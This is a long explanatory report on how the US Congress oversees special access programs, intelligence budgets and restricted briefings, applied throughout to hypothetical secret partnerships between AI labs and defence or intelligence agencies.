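The Pentagon protects its most sensitive classified work in special access programs (SAPs), and the intelligence agencies protect theirs in controlled access programs. Both are open only to people on an access list, so a security clearance alone is not enough.

The Department of Defense last rewrote its rules for special access programs in September 2024. Its *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows these programs when a statute requires them, or when the threat to particular information is "exceptional" and ordinary classification would not be enough. A model that finds unknown flaws in a foreign military's networks might well qualify, but a chatbot that drafts memos probably would not, even on a Top Secret network.

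### The kinds of program

The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), a companion instruction, defines three kinds of SAP:

- **Acknowledged:** officials may confirm that the program exists, but its details are secret.
- **Unacknowledged:** nobody may confirm that the program exists to a person without access.
- **Waived:** an unacknowledged program for which the defence secretary has also waived normal reporting to Congress.

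Controlled access programs protect intelligence sources, methods and activities. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Controlled Access Programs* describes a hierarchy of "control systems", compartments and sub-compartments. One control system, Special Intelligence, covers intercepted communications, so a lab that trained a model on intercepted messages would probably be working within that system. Only the director of national intelligence or the principal deputy can create a controlled access program. They may keep a program's existence secret if a statute requires it, or if revealing the program would expose part of what it protects and they have no other way to protect that information.

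Intelligence agencies manage their controlled access programs separately from the Pentagon's special access programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*. An engineer on a joint project might therefore need approval under both systems.

| Program | Who in Congress can learn about it | Notice before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged or unacknowledged SAP | Members of the defence committees and a few aides; the intelligence committees too, if it concerns intelligence | 30 days |
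| Waived SAP | The chair, the senior minority member, the staff directors and one security manager of each committee | 30 days, on the wording of the statute |
| Controlled access program | The intelligence and appropriations committees and four party leaders | Required, with no waiting period |

### What the Pentagon has to report

The main statute on the Pentagon's special access programs (SAPs) is 10 U.S.C. 119. By March 1 each year, the defence secretary must send the armed services and appropriations committees a report with the total budget request for SAPs. For each program, the report must include a brief description, the main milestones, past spending and estimated costs for the next several years. A second report, due by February 1, lists new programs, justifies their special status and identifies similar existing programs.

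The Pentagon may not start a program until it has notified the committees and waited 30 days. The statute does not give the committees a veto during that time, but they can object and later refuse to fund the program.

If the Pentagon started a $300 million SAP to build an AI system for attacking networks, committee members would learn roughly what it was for and what it cost. The statute does not require the reports to cover the legal basis for using the system, how often it failed in testing, or which of the lab's safeguards the Pentagon had asked to remove, so members would have to think to ask about these.

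The secretary can leave information out of the reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. He must then give that information, and his reason for the waiver, to the chair and ranking minority member of each defence committee. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long campaigned against excessive secrecy, counts eight such members. The statute also lists the two appropriations subcommittees on defence, so there could be as many as 12. The Gang of Eight, who receive restricted briefings on covert action, are a different group.

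On paper, the waiver is fairly narrow because it covers the contents of the reports but not the 30-day notice. A similar law for nuclear weapons programs allows officials to waive the notice. However, section 119 does not specify what its notice must contain, and the Pentagon's rules deny most committee members access to waived programs. A notice containing only a code name might satisfy the statute while giving those members almost no information.

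In 2021, Congress tried to protect its access by amending the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*. The amendment bars the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defence committees' access to classified programs, including SAPs. It does not explain how this ban fits with the waiver. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction still restricts access to waived programs to committee leaders and a few aides.

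The way the Pentagon organises its programs creates another gap. It groups them under broad "umbrellas", divides these into compartments and sub-compartments, and tries to fit new secrets into existing programs. The instruction treats a program at any level as a SAP, but it explicitly requires the 30-day wait only for new umbrellas. Officials could apparently add an AI capability to an existing cyber compartment without waiting. They would still have to notify the committees, and members with access to the umbrella could normally see its compartments.

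Intelligence agencies face a stricter rule. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires them to notify Congress before creating even a sub-compartment. They also may not spend money on any created since December 2024 until they have notified Congress. They must brief the committees at least twice a year and list every active compartment annually.

### How the access list works

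Someone who already has access to a special access program must nominate each new member and explain why that person needs the information and what they would contribute. The nominee needs the right clearance, must sign a separate nondisclosure agreement and may have to take a polygraph test. The Pentagon's policy limits access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary".

Rank alone does not qualify anyone for access. A colonel may be unable to read about the work of an officer on her own staff, and a lab's chief technology officer may be unable to read about the work of some of the lab's engineers. The restrictions also hinder ordinary work. John Plumb, a Pentagon official, said in Government Executive's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* (2024) that they make it "very difficult to talk back and forth even between components".

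The rules give some people broader access. Each year the deputy defence secretary approves a list of posts whose holders can see all Pentagon SAPs. Pentagon policy also accepts a contribution to oversight as a reason for access. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives members of its oversight committee access to all controlled access programs, unless the chair decides otherwise.

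Unacknowledged work also needs an innocent explanation for why engineers work in a locked room and why payments come from an unfamiliar office. A 1992 draft of the Pentagon's security rules for contractors allowed cover stories for such programs if they were believable and revealed nothing about the real contract. The 2024 instruction still refers to contractors with "formalized cover protections". At a lab, managers might describe the work as an ordinary cybersecurity project. The lie would hide the work from foreign spies, but it would also mislead a safety researcher trying to find out how colleagues were using a model.

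The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which grants most facility clearances, normally also inspects contractors. The Pentagon can "carve out" a special access program so that DCSA has no part in inspecting it, and it plans to end DCSA's role in all such programs by July 2029. The part of the department responsible for each program will then choose another security office, which must apply at least the same standards. This should let in fewer outsiders and provide inspectors who know the program better. But the military service that wants the program to succeed could also be choosing who inspects it.

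Financial auditors can still gain access, but they may not learn much about the work. The Department of Defense has a special process that gives auditors and other specialists the information they need while limiting detailed briefings. An auditor might confirm that a lab correctly billed 4,000 hours of engineering time without learning that the engineers spent them removing a model's refusals.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, can get access for specific projects, usually after the Pentagon has consulted the leaders of the defence committees. The Pentagon's inspector general has also investigated such work. In one inquiry into two Air Force programs, one of which included special access projects, the office partly substantiated two of five allegations and rejected the other three.

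Contractors may not give SAP material to members of Congress or their staff unless the director of the Pentagon's central SAP office approves. A lab engineer who thought a committee had received a misleading briefing would therefore need permission from that office, which also manages the Pentagon's dealings with Congress on SAPs, before she could show the committee her evidence.

### The A-12

The Navy developed the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, as a special access program. In 1988 it gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, reviewed the Pentagon's main aircraft programs in April 1990 and told Congress that he would keep the A-12 but wanted fewer of them. On June 1 the contractors told the Navy that they would exceed the ceiling, could not absorb the loss and would miss the first-flight date.

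The Navy asked one of its senior lawyers, Chester Paul Beach, to find out why the news had come so late. He reported in November 1990 that the contractors' own cost data had pointed to trouble well before Cheney's review. Financial analysts had noticed, but the program's managers preferred more hopeful estimates. Beach blamed an "abiding cultural problem" in which people were reluctant to pass bad news upwards. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, and the contractors' lawsuit over the cancellation lasted more than two decades.

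Special access probably made it easier for the optimists to prevail, because it left fewer independent experts who could check their figures and fewer reporters who might hear about the dispute. But secrecy was probably not the main cause. Cheney had authority over every SAP in the Pentagon, and the analysts who saw the problem had access to this one. Many programs without special access also go badly over budget.

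The case matters for AI because it shows that the right people can have access to a program and still not be told about its problems. If a lab's testers found that a model behaved unpredictably on a military network, the project's managers would have similar reasons to hope for a better result next month. A committee chair with full access would learn about the problem only if someone included it in a briefing.

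### Timber Wind

Secrecy was the problem with Timber Wind, a program to build a nuclear-powered rocket for the missile defence effort that President Reagan had started. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the program was once unacknowledged. The public learned of it in April 1991, when Steven Aftergood of the federation released leaked documents. They included a study of a possible test flight around Antarctica, in which the estimated chance of the reactor crashing in New Zealand was 1 in 2,325.

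The Pentagon's inspector general audited the program and reported in December 1992 that officials had not adequately justified its special access status. Officials had reasons for some secrecy, since an enemy could have learned from the rocket's design and intended use, but those reasons did not obviously require hiding the whole program, including a safety question that concerned people in another country.

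The audit shows that an internal overseer can examine a SAP and reject the justification for it. But the report came about five years after the program began and more than a year after the leak. A lab's unacknowledged project might stay secret for just as long if nobody leaked it, and by then its model would be obsolete.

### The review that Congress dropped

The 2024 rules were meant partly to make secrets easier to share within the military and to end special protection once it is no longer needed. Senators wanted an independent review of how well agencies managed such programs. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a report on the committee's bill, describes a section that would have required the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence community to jointly review SAPs and controlled access programs.

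Congress passed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* without that section in its intelligence part. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* tells agencies to follow all direction in the committee's earlier report. But that report only summarises what the dropped section would have required, so it is doubtful that the inspectors general have to carry out the review.

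### How much of an AI project could stay hidden

A secret AI project needs skilled people, computing power and data. How visible these are to outsiders depends mainly on whether the project adapts an existing model or trains a new one.

An agency that used secret data to tune a lab's finished model for breaking into networks might need 30 engineers and 400 advanced chips. The chips would use less than 0.6 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, and could fit in part of an existing classified data centre. Colleagues might notice that the engineers had moved to a locked floor, but people outside the lab would probably notice nothing.

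A new frontier model would be much harder to hide. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes use on average. The electricity company, the chip supplier and local planning officials would know about a site of that size, and anyone with satellite images could find it. Its purpose would be easy to disguise, though, because labs also build huge data centres for commercial reasons, and electricity use does not reveal what the chips are computing.

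The agency could not rent space in an ordinary data centre, because it must handle SAP material in facilities accredited for the purpose. The guards, separate networks and cleared technicians might give outsiders another clue. The same would be true if the agency used little computing power to tune an existing model but then ran many thousands of copies of it.

Staff can also reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. This clue is weaker for AI because labs already keep much of their research private for commercial reasons. A sudden increase in job advertisements that require clearances might reveal more. The sellers of a large commercial dataset would know who had bought it, but outsiders would not see an agency hand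 over its own intercepts.

At best, the outside traces would show that a large project existed, but not what the model could do, whom the agency used it against or whether it had failed its tests. Someone inside the Pentagon could find out more, because the central SAP office keeps a single register of accredited facilities and people with access. An overseer who could read it might notice that a cyber compartment had grown from 40 names to 400 and that many of the new people worked for the same lab. Adapting a model is cheaper and more likely than a large project, but it would leave few traces even in the register.

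### What compartments protect

Compartments limit how much one spy can steal, and they make a leak less likely by reducing the number of people with access. Suppose, hypothetically, that each person with access to a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If 2,000 employees have access, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% a year. If 40 do, it is about 0.4%. Limiting access is particularly useful for model weights because a thief who copies them once has the whole model.

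Compartments also let agencies share some secrets that they might otherwise withhold. An intelligence service is more likely to give a lab its intercepts if it knows which 40 people will read them. A compartment also need not hide a program from every elected official, since officials must report even a waived SAP to the leaders of the defence committees, who come from both parties.

By the same arithmetic, a few overseers would add little risk to any one program. Adding ten people to a list of 40 would raise the chance of a leak from about 0.4% to 0.5% a year. A security officer could fairly object that overseers pose a greater risk than other people on the list, because one who examines 50 programs can betray all 50. Agencies could reduce that danger by assigning each overseer to a few related programs, but the overseer might then miss a project that officials had divided among several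 compartments.

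## Secret budgets and the limits of Congress's spending power

Even a program with only 40 people on its access list needs funding, and under the Constitution an agency can draw money from the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it by law. Congress can refuse the money, attach conditions to it or demand an explanation first. For intelligence work, Congress does most of this in documents the public cannot read.

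### Two programs and two published totals

The National Intelligence Program, which the director of national intelligence oversees, pays for the CIA and other intelligence work that serves the whole government. The defence secretary controls the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $81.9 billion for the national program, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* requests $50.0 billion for the military program.

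The military request is 49% higher than the previous year's, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists as $33.6 billion. The department's only public explanation is that the total fits the secretary's strategic priorities.

No law required the government to publish either total before 2007. Congress now requires it to publish the national total within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, a rule that ODNI's *IC Budget* traces to the advice of the 9/11 Commission. The commission also wanted a total published for each agency, but Congress did not require this. The defence secretary publishes the military total by choice.

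Officials have a sound reason to hide budget details. If a published budget showed that the NSA had tripled its spending on attacking one kind of encryption in a year, a foreign intelligence service would know which encryption to replace.

### Following the money for 2026

Fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

| Stage | What the public could read | Who could read the details |
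|---|---|---|
| Request, June 2025 | A total of $81.9 billion for the national program | Budget officials, and members and cleared staff of the relevant committees |
| Senate committee's bill, July 2025 | The bill and a report on it, mostly without amounts | The intelligence and appropriations committees, the president, and any senator who follows the secrecy rules |
| Authorisation act, December 2025 | The act, mostly without amounts | The same committees, the president, and officials to whom the president passes the relevant parts |
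| Appropriation | Large defence totals | The appropriations committees and the agencies |
| Spending | Almost nothing | Agency finance staff, White House budget officials, and committees that receive reports |
| End of the year, October 2026 | The final totals | The same people as before |

An authorisation act permits spending and sets limits on it, while an appropriation provides the money. In the 2026 authorisation act, the U.S. Congress set the amounts for intelligence in a "classified Schedule of Authorizations", a secret list that accompanies the act. The president may not publish any of the list beyond the total unless the law requires it or carrying out the budget makes it necessary. One of the few public amounts is $678.9 million for the director of national intelligence's management account, and the schedule adds a secret amount to it.

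The schedule is part of a classified annex, which contains amounts and instructions that a bill or committee report omits from its public text. Unlike the annex's instructions, the schedule has the status of law because the act incorporates it. Under the National Security Act, an intelligence agency can generally spend appropriated money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorised. If the schedule allowed $90 million for adapting a lab's model, the agency could add money from elsewhere only for an unforeseen need of higher priority, and it would have to notify Congress.

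The annex's instructions, which might tell the NSA to test the adapted model before using it, are weaker. The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that committee instructions about how to spend a lump sum do not legally bind an agency unless Congress puts them in the statute. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence still says in its public explanation of the 2026 act that the executive branch "shall comply" with the committees' directions. Agencies usually do, because the same committees will write next year's bill.

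Most of the money comes through the annual defence appropriations bill. The Senate's version for 2027 provides nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. A member of the public could not work out from the bill how much an agency planned to spend on frontier models.

At the end of October 2026, the department announced that Congress had appropriated $30.9 billion for the military program (Newsroom America, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026). That was $2.7 billion less than the request. Outsiders cannot tell what Congress refused to fund, or whether it paid for the same work through another bill.

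### What the 2013 leak showed

In August 2013 the *Washington Post* published parts of a secret budget summary that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had given it. The national total of $52.6 billion was already public, but the summary showed how the agencies planned to divide it. The CIA was to receive $14.7 billion, well above many outside estimates and more than the NSA's $10.8 billion.

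It also revealed that the NSA had set aside $278 million that year to pay telecommunications firms for access to their networks. Another project spent roughly $250 million a year on work with technology companies to make commercial products easier for the NSA to exploit, sometimes without the companies' knowledge. Each amounted to about 0.5% of the total, so cancelling either one would hardly have changed the published figure, although both affected products that ordinary people used.

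A secret agreement with an AI lab could be just as hard to notice. One contract with a $200 million ceiling would make up about 0.15% of the two intelligence requests for 2027. The *Post* withheld most of the document after officials warned about sources and methods, accepting that some of this detail should stay secret. But an enemy would probably have learned little from a single combined figure for payments to American companies.

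### Accounts that citizens cannot demand

The Constitution also requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of public money "from time to time". William Richardson, a Pennsylvania taxpayer, sued because he thought the CIA's secret accounts broke this rule.

In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court dismissed Richardson's case by five votes to four without deciding whether he was right. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Richardson lacked standing, the right to bring a lawsuit, because the secrecy had harmed him no more than it had harmed any other taxpayer. Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could sue, and took this as a sign that the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress and the voters. Justice Potter Stewart dissented, arguing that Richardson had standing because he claimed the government owed him information and had refused to supply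 it.

Stewart's argument is more convincing about voters, who can hardly punish a politician for spending they don't know about. Burger's answer makes more sense for Congress, since its members can demand the accounts and change the law. In 1998 the Court allowed voters to sue for information that a campaign finance statute entitled them to, so Congress could probably create a similar right to some intelligence accounts, though it has shown little interest in doing so.

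The law Richardson attacked, the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, also relaxes the CIA's internal accounting. A federal payment normally needs a voucher, a record showing what the government bought and from whom. For "confidential, extraordinary, or emergency" purposes, the CIA director can simply certify the amount, and the certificate serves as the voucher. This makes sense for paying a foreign informant, who could be killed if his name appeared on a receipt. The wording also seems to allow a confidential payment to an AI lab, though an American company doesn't face the same danger. The CIA must notify Congress of "novel and significant" expenditures under the act, and the 2026 authorisation act includes a provision on guidance about which expenditures qualify.

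A recent fraud shows how secrecy can defeat ordinary financial checks. David Rush, a former senior CIA official, admitted inventing classified programs to divert nearly $200 million, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme* (2026). Before his plea, The Washington Times (2026) described press reports that he had passed off one invented special access program as a plan to keep the government running after a disaster such as a nuclear war. Most of his CIA colleagues could not see what the program did, and he allegedly used it to persuade a defence contractor to buy large amounts of gold.

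The secrecy protected him only until FBI agents found 303 gold bars at his home. But the case should still worry a lab's finance department. An employee who receives an odd request from a supposed compartment can ask the company's security officer or contracting officer about it, but she may not be allowed to ask anyone who could tell her whether the program makes sense.

Even the White House may have trouble getting answers about secret intelligence spending. Raw Story's *CIA stonewalls the White House as the probe into its black budget* (2026) relays an NBC News report that the Office of Management and Budget has been reviewing that spending. One unnamed source said CIA staff often came to meetings without the answers the office had requested. The CIA called the allegations "demonstrably false". The dispute is hard to judge from outside, and the office's director, Russell Vought, had already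 criticized the agencies' spending. Still, his office controls how agencies receive their appropriated money, so it has more power to insist on answers than almost anyone in Congress.

### Gaps in what the committees receive

Members of the House Intelligence Committee can read the schedule and the agencies' justification documents, and they too say the accounts are incomplete. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, the committee's 2027 bill states that the amount of funding missing from those documents, and insufficiently reported during the year, "is significant". The bill directs intelligence leaders to give Congress the full cost of every program, project and activity.

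The committee gives no public amount, so "significant" could mean millions or billions. The committee also wants more control over the agencies, which gives it a reason to complain. But its members have seen the secret documents, and the audit record supports them. Intelligence agencies have had to produce audited financial statements annually since 2014, and only one of the 18 has earned a clean audit. Poor bookkeeping could explain many of the gaps without any intent to mislead. The committee evidently suspects such intent in some cases, because House Intelligence Committee (2026) says the bill would ban agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees, and cites the Rush case.

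The same bill would significantly increase funding for "expanded access and use of frontier AI models" in intelligence and cyber work, but the public text omits the amount. If the bill passes, the committee will have approved the increase despite complaining that it cannot fully trace what agencies already spend.

### When a partnership needs hardly any public money

Better accounts would help Congress oversee only the money the government spends. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion. By early 1944, officials could no longer hide its needs in general army funds, so they had to explain the project to three leaders of the House of Representatives to get more money. By contrast, private investors have already paid for much of the work a secret AI project would need.

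Suppose a lab trains a model with $5 billion of its investors' money and gives the NSA access for 30 days under the voluntary framework. The lab pays for the chips, the electricity and its own engineers. The NSA assigns 15 analysts, who each cost $250,000 a year including overheads, so the review costs the agency about $310,000 in staff time. An appropriations committee that disliked the arrangement would find almost no spending to cut. The administration's request that labs pause their code-breaking research may have cost the government even less.

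The AI lab may get something in return that never appears in a budget, such as briefings on foreign spies or the goodwill of officials who can impose export controls. Federal law provides for this kind of exchange through cooperative research and development agreements, which let a federal laboratory accept money, staff and equipment from a company and provide staff and equipment in return, but not pay the company. Congress created these agreements to help businesses use federal research, and most do not involve secrecy.

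Officials have used outside money to evade Congress before. In 1984 Congress barred intelligence agencies from funding the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. White House staff then obtained about $32 million from Saudi Arabia, raised more from private donors, and diverted profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Congress later restricted intelligence agencies' use of money it had not appropriated by requiring them to report the activities funded with it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2027 bill takes the same approach, permitting the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, to use outside money in limited circumstances for arrangements with foreign countries.

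That law covers funds "available to an intelligence agency". If an investor's money stays in the lab's bank account and the lab spends it on its own computers, the agency has probably received no funds, however useful the model is to it. Officials in the Contra case also defied a ban, whereas a lab that volunteers its model may be doing what Congress would want, though Congress may not hear about the arrangement in time to decide whether it wants it.

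### Where Congress still has something to withhold

Testing a model for a month is cheap, but using it every day is expensive. A lab might lend a model to 15 analysts, but it is unlikely to serve a million soldiers for free for long, because every answer uses computing power. The Pentagon's large deployments therefore depend on contracts, and the House committee's planned increase suggests that intelligence agencies also need to pay for wider use. If Congress refused the money, it would hurt the agency more than a lab with plenty of commercial customers. That may be enough, since Congress is mainly trying to control the agency.

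Classified computing costs public money even if a lab builds the secure data centre with its own funds. The government would still have to accredit the centre, connect it to classified networks and supply any secret data. Federal employees do that work, and Congress funds their salaries.

Those salaries are almost the partnership's only cost, so they may give Congress its best means of controlling it. Spending laws often forbid agencies to use money for a stated purpose. The House bill, for example, would deny national intelligence money to the national laboratories unless they refuse entry to people from countries such as China and Russia. Congress could similarly bar an agency from spending money to test, adapt or operate a frontier model until it has described the work to the intelligence committees. The NSA's 15 analysts could not then lawfully start their review, even though the lab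 had supplied the model free. An official who knowingly broke such a condition in an appropriations act could be prosecuted under the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending that Congress has not permitted.

Congress could write this condition without knowing which partnerships exist. But Congress would still rely on officials to apply it honestly to secret work, and government lawyers might decide that an informal conversation with a lab was not "testing". The condition also would not restrict the lab, which could continue the same research alone. To control the lab, Congress would have to pass an ordinary regulatory law, which a president who liked the partnership could veto.

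Spending bills are different because agencies need new ones regularly, and either chamber can refuse to pass one without a condition it wants. But a refusal threatens everything else in the bill, including soldiers' pay. When the chambers cannot agree, they often pass a continuing resolution, which mostly carries forward the previous year's funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the military operated under one for all of fiscal year 2025, the first time it had done so for a full year. A committee would have to care a great deal about stopping a single AI partnership to risk a $1.1 trillion bill over it.

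## How Congress is told, and how few members are told

Congress can refuse to fund a secret partnership only if it learns about it in time. The National Security Act of 1947 sets out the main duties to inform Congress about intelligence work. These duties are broadly worded, but agencies decide much of what must be reported, and the president can sometimes limit who is told to eight members.

### What officials must report

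Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, and must promptly report illegal ones. Activities can start without the committees' approval. The law gives officials no authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure.

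The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* places a similar duty on agency heads. They must also give either committee any material it requests, including the legal basis for an activity, but only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Congress expected officials to withhold details only in "extremely rare circumstances", according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*.

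The strictest rules concern covert action, government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written "finding" that the action is necessary and important to national security. The finding must state whether anyone outside the government and its contractors is expected to fund the action or play a significant part in it. So if a lab without a contract helped the CIA spread propaganda abroad, the committees should learn that an outsider was involved, though not necessarily which one.

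The president normally reports a finding to both committees before the action begins. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform them "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. President Reagan kept secret arms sales to Iran from the committees for about ten months in 1986. Congress rewrote the law in 1991, partly in response, but still did not define "timely".

### From 535 members to eight

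In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may report a covert action to the Gang of Eight instead of the full intelligence committees. The eight are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

| What officials report | Who hears about it | Members | Share of Congress |
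|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified programs | All voting members | 535 | 100% |
| Most intelligence activities and covert actions | Both intelligence committees | About 42 | 8% |
| Restricted covert actions | Gang of Eight | 8 | 1.5% |
| Especially sensitive intelligence collection | "Gang of Four", the committees' leaders | 4 | 0.7% |

The Senate committee had 17 members when it voted on its bill in May 2026, and the House committee has about 25. Democrats won both chambers in November (Curlee, *After Good Faith*, 2026), so from January they will decide what the committees investigate and which documents they request.

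Unlike briefings on waived special access programs, Gang of Four briefings have no basis in statute. The practice began before the committees existed, and agencies and committee leaders have accepted it.

In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to give the committees, rather than the president, the power to restrict briefings on covert action. The White House threatened a veto, and the House accepted milder changes from the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). The president must now give the eight leaders written reasons for the restriction and give every committee member a general description of the finding. After 180 days he must either let all the members read the finding or give the eight leaders fresh reasons, which he can do repeatedly. A lab might replace a frontier model used in a covert operation before the other members could read about the operation.

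### What a briefed member cannot do

Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained in 2006 that members of the Gang of Eight could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, a later chairman, said that the administration and the agencies "called the shots" under President George W. Bush, and that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings.

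The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* points out that the ban on telling colleagues looks more like a convention than a binding rule. Committee leaders have occasionally broken it. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee around 1980, recalled that he and his Republican counterpart kept some briefings to themselves and shared others with the whole committee. But a leader who shares a secret against an agency's wishes may get a less detailed briefing next time.

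### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On July 17, 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney met Senator Jay Rockefeller for a briefing on a secret NSA program. Since 2001, the agency had been listening to international communications of people in the United States without warrants. Rockefeller had been the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee since January, but his staff said this was his first briefing on the program, UPI (2005) reported.

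Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. He said he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" (quoted in Media Matters, 2006). He put a copy of the letter in a secure place and released it in December 2005, after the *New York Times* revealed the program. House Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi had also objected in writing, but could not release her letter because it was classified.

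The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, told The Washington Times (2005) that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch, and that "feigning helplessness" is not one of them. Roberts remembered Rockefeller supporting the program at briefings, most recently two weeks earlier. Cheney later dismissed the letter as Rockefeller's attempt to protect himself and said that nobody in the crucial meetings had objected, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*.

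Roberts has a point, since Rockefeller could have taken his doubts to the other briefed members. But most of a senator's powers depend on other senators' votes. Rockefeller could not have asked the Senate to cut off the money without explaining what it paid for.

Cheney's point is weaker because, even if nobody objected, members who could not ask a lawyer could not easily judge whether the program was legal. Justice Department lawyers who could study it concluded in March 2004 that part of it lacked a legal basis. Senior officials prepared to resign, and President Bush changed the program.

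The briefings also gave the administration political cover. Shrader's *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* describes Bush and his advisers suggesting that Congress had fully vetted the program. The legal basis for telling so few members is also doubtful. Dennis Blair, who became director of national intelligence in 2009, told the Senate committee that the program was not a covert action. If so, the Federation of American Scientists explains, the Gang of Eight limits should not have applied to it.

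### Leaders left out in 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes have concerned open military attacks, but they show how easily a president can drop a custom. Before American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the White House told the Republican leaders of both chambers, according to Ferris and Rimmer's *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer got a cursory call. Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025) reports that the White House briefed the senior Republicans on the intelligence committees but not the senior Democrats, Mark Warner and Jim Himes. Himes learned of the attack from social media.

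Leaving out one party's members probably broke a custom rather than the Gang of Eight law, which covers covert actions and excludes traditional military activities. PolitiFact's *Did Trump violate War Powers Act by bombing Iran* describes the omission as a break with a precedent "enshrined in federal law", which seems too strong.

Practice has varied since then. In January 2026 the administration gave Congress no advance notice of its operation in Venezuela. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said notice could have jeopardised the mission and soldiers' lives. He briefed the eight leaders two days after the operation. OPB's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026) reports that in February the White House notified them shortly before new strikes on Iran.

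If the president restricts notice of a covert action, the statute still requires him to notify leaders of both parties, so he could not lawfully tell only his own party's. No such requirement applies to a Gang of Four briefing about an AI project.

### Which duties reach an AI partnership

How Congress is told and how many members are told depend on what the government does with the model. The table shows how the act and the military rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) would apply to five hypothetical uses.

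| Use of a lab's model | Probable status | Who should hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA runs a secret propaganda campaign abroad | Covert action | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight |
| The NSA analyses intercepted messages | Intelligence activity | Intelligence committees or, by custom, Gang of Four |
| The military secretly attacks a foreign network | Usually a traditional military activity | Defence committees, within 48 hours for sensitive operations and otherwise quarterly |
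| The NSA tests an unreleased model that a lab volunteers | Unclear | Perhaps nobody |
| The Commerce Department tests the same model | Probably not an intelligence activity | Nobody under these provisions |

A voluntary NSA test is almost certainly not a covert action, because its purpose is to learn about a model rather than to influence events abroad. It is harder to say whether the test is an "intelligence activity," because the act says the term includes covert action and financial intelligence but does not otherwise define it.

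The best argument for notifying Congress comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Congressional Notification*, a directive to the agencies. It calls for written notice of significant activities that the president specifically directs, substantial changes in the known vulnerabilities of intelligence systems, and activities likely to have significant effects on Americans' privacy. Officials who are unsure should notify Congress. The first criterion may apply because President Trump ordered the NSA to help set up the testing process, and the second because a model that can break into defended networks could expose weaknesses in the agencies' own systems.

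Government lawyers could reasonably reply that the test is security work, because the NSA protects government networks as well as spying on foreign ones. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2027 bill might help them argue that examining an American company's product is not intelligence, because it would limit the definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Five Republican senators explained that they wanted to keep intelligence agencies out of domestic matters, and they did not mention AI testing.

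The directive's preference for notice seems to favour reporting a test that reveals a serious danger, especially if the NSA then adopts the model for spying. The committees might never hear about a routine test with an unremarkable result. The agency head decides whether to report an activity, and the directive's 14-day deadline starts only after he decides to do so. The NSA also left room for judgment when it told staff, in an internal notice in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, that a proposed activity meeting one of its criteria "may" be significant.

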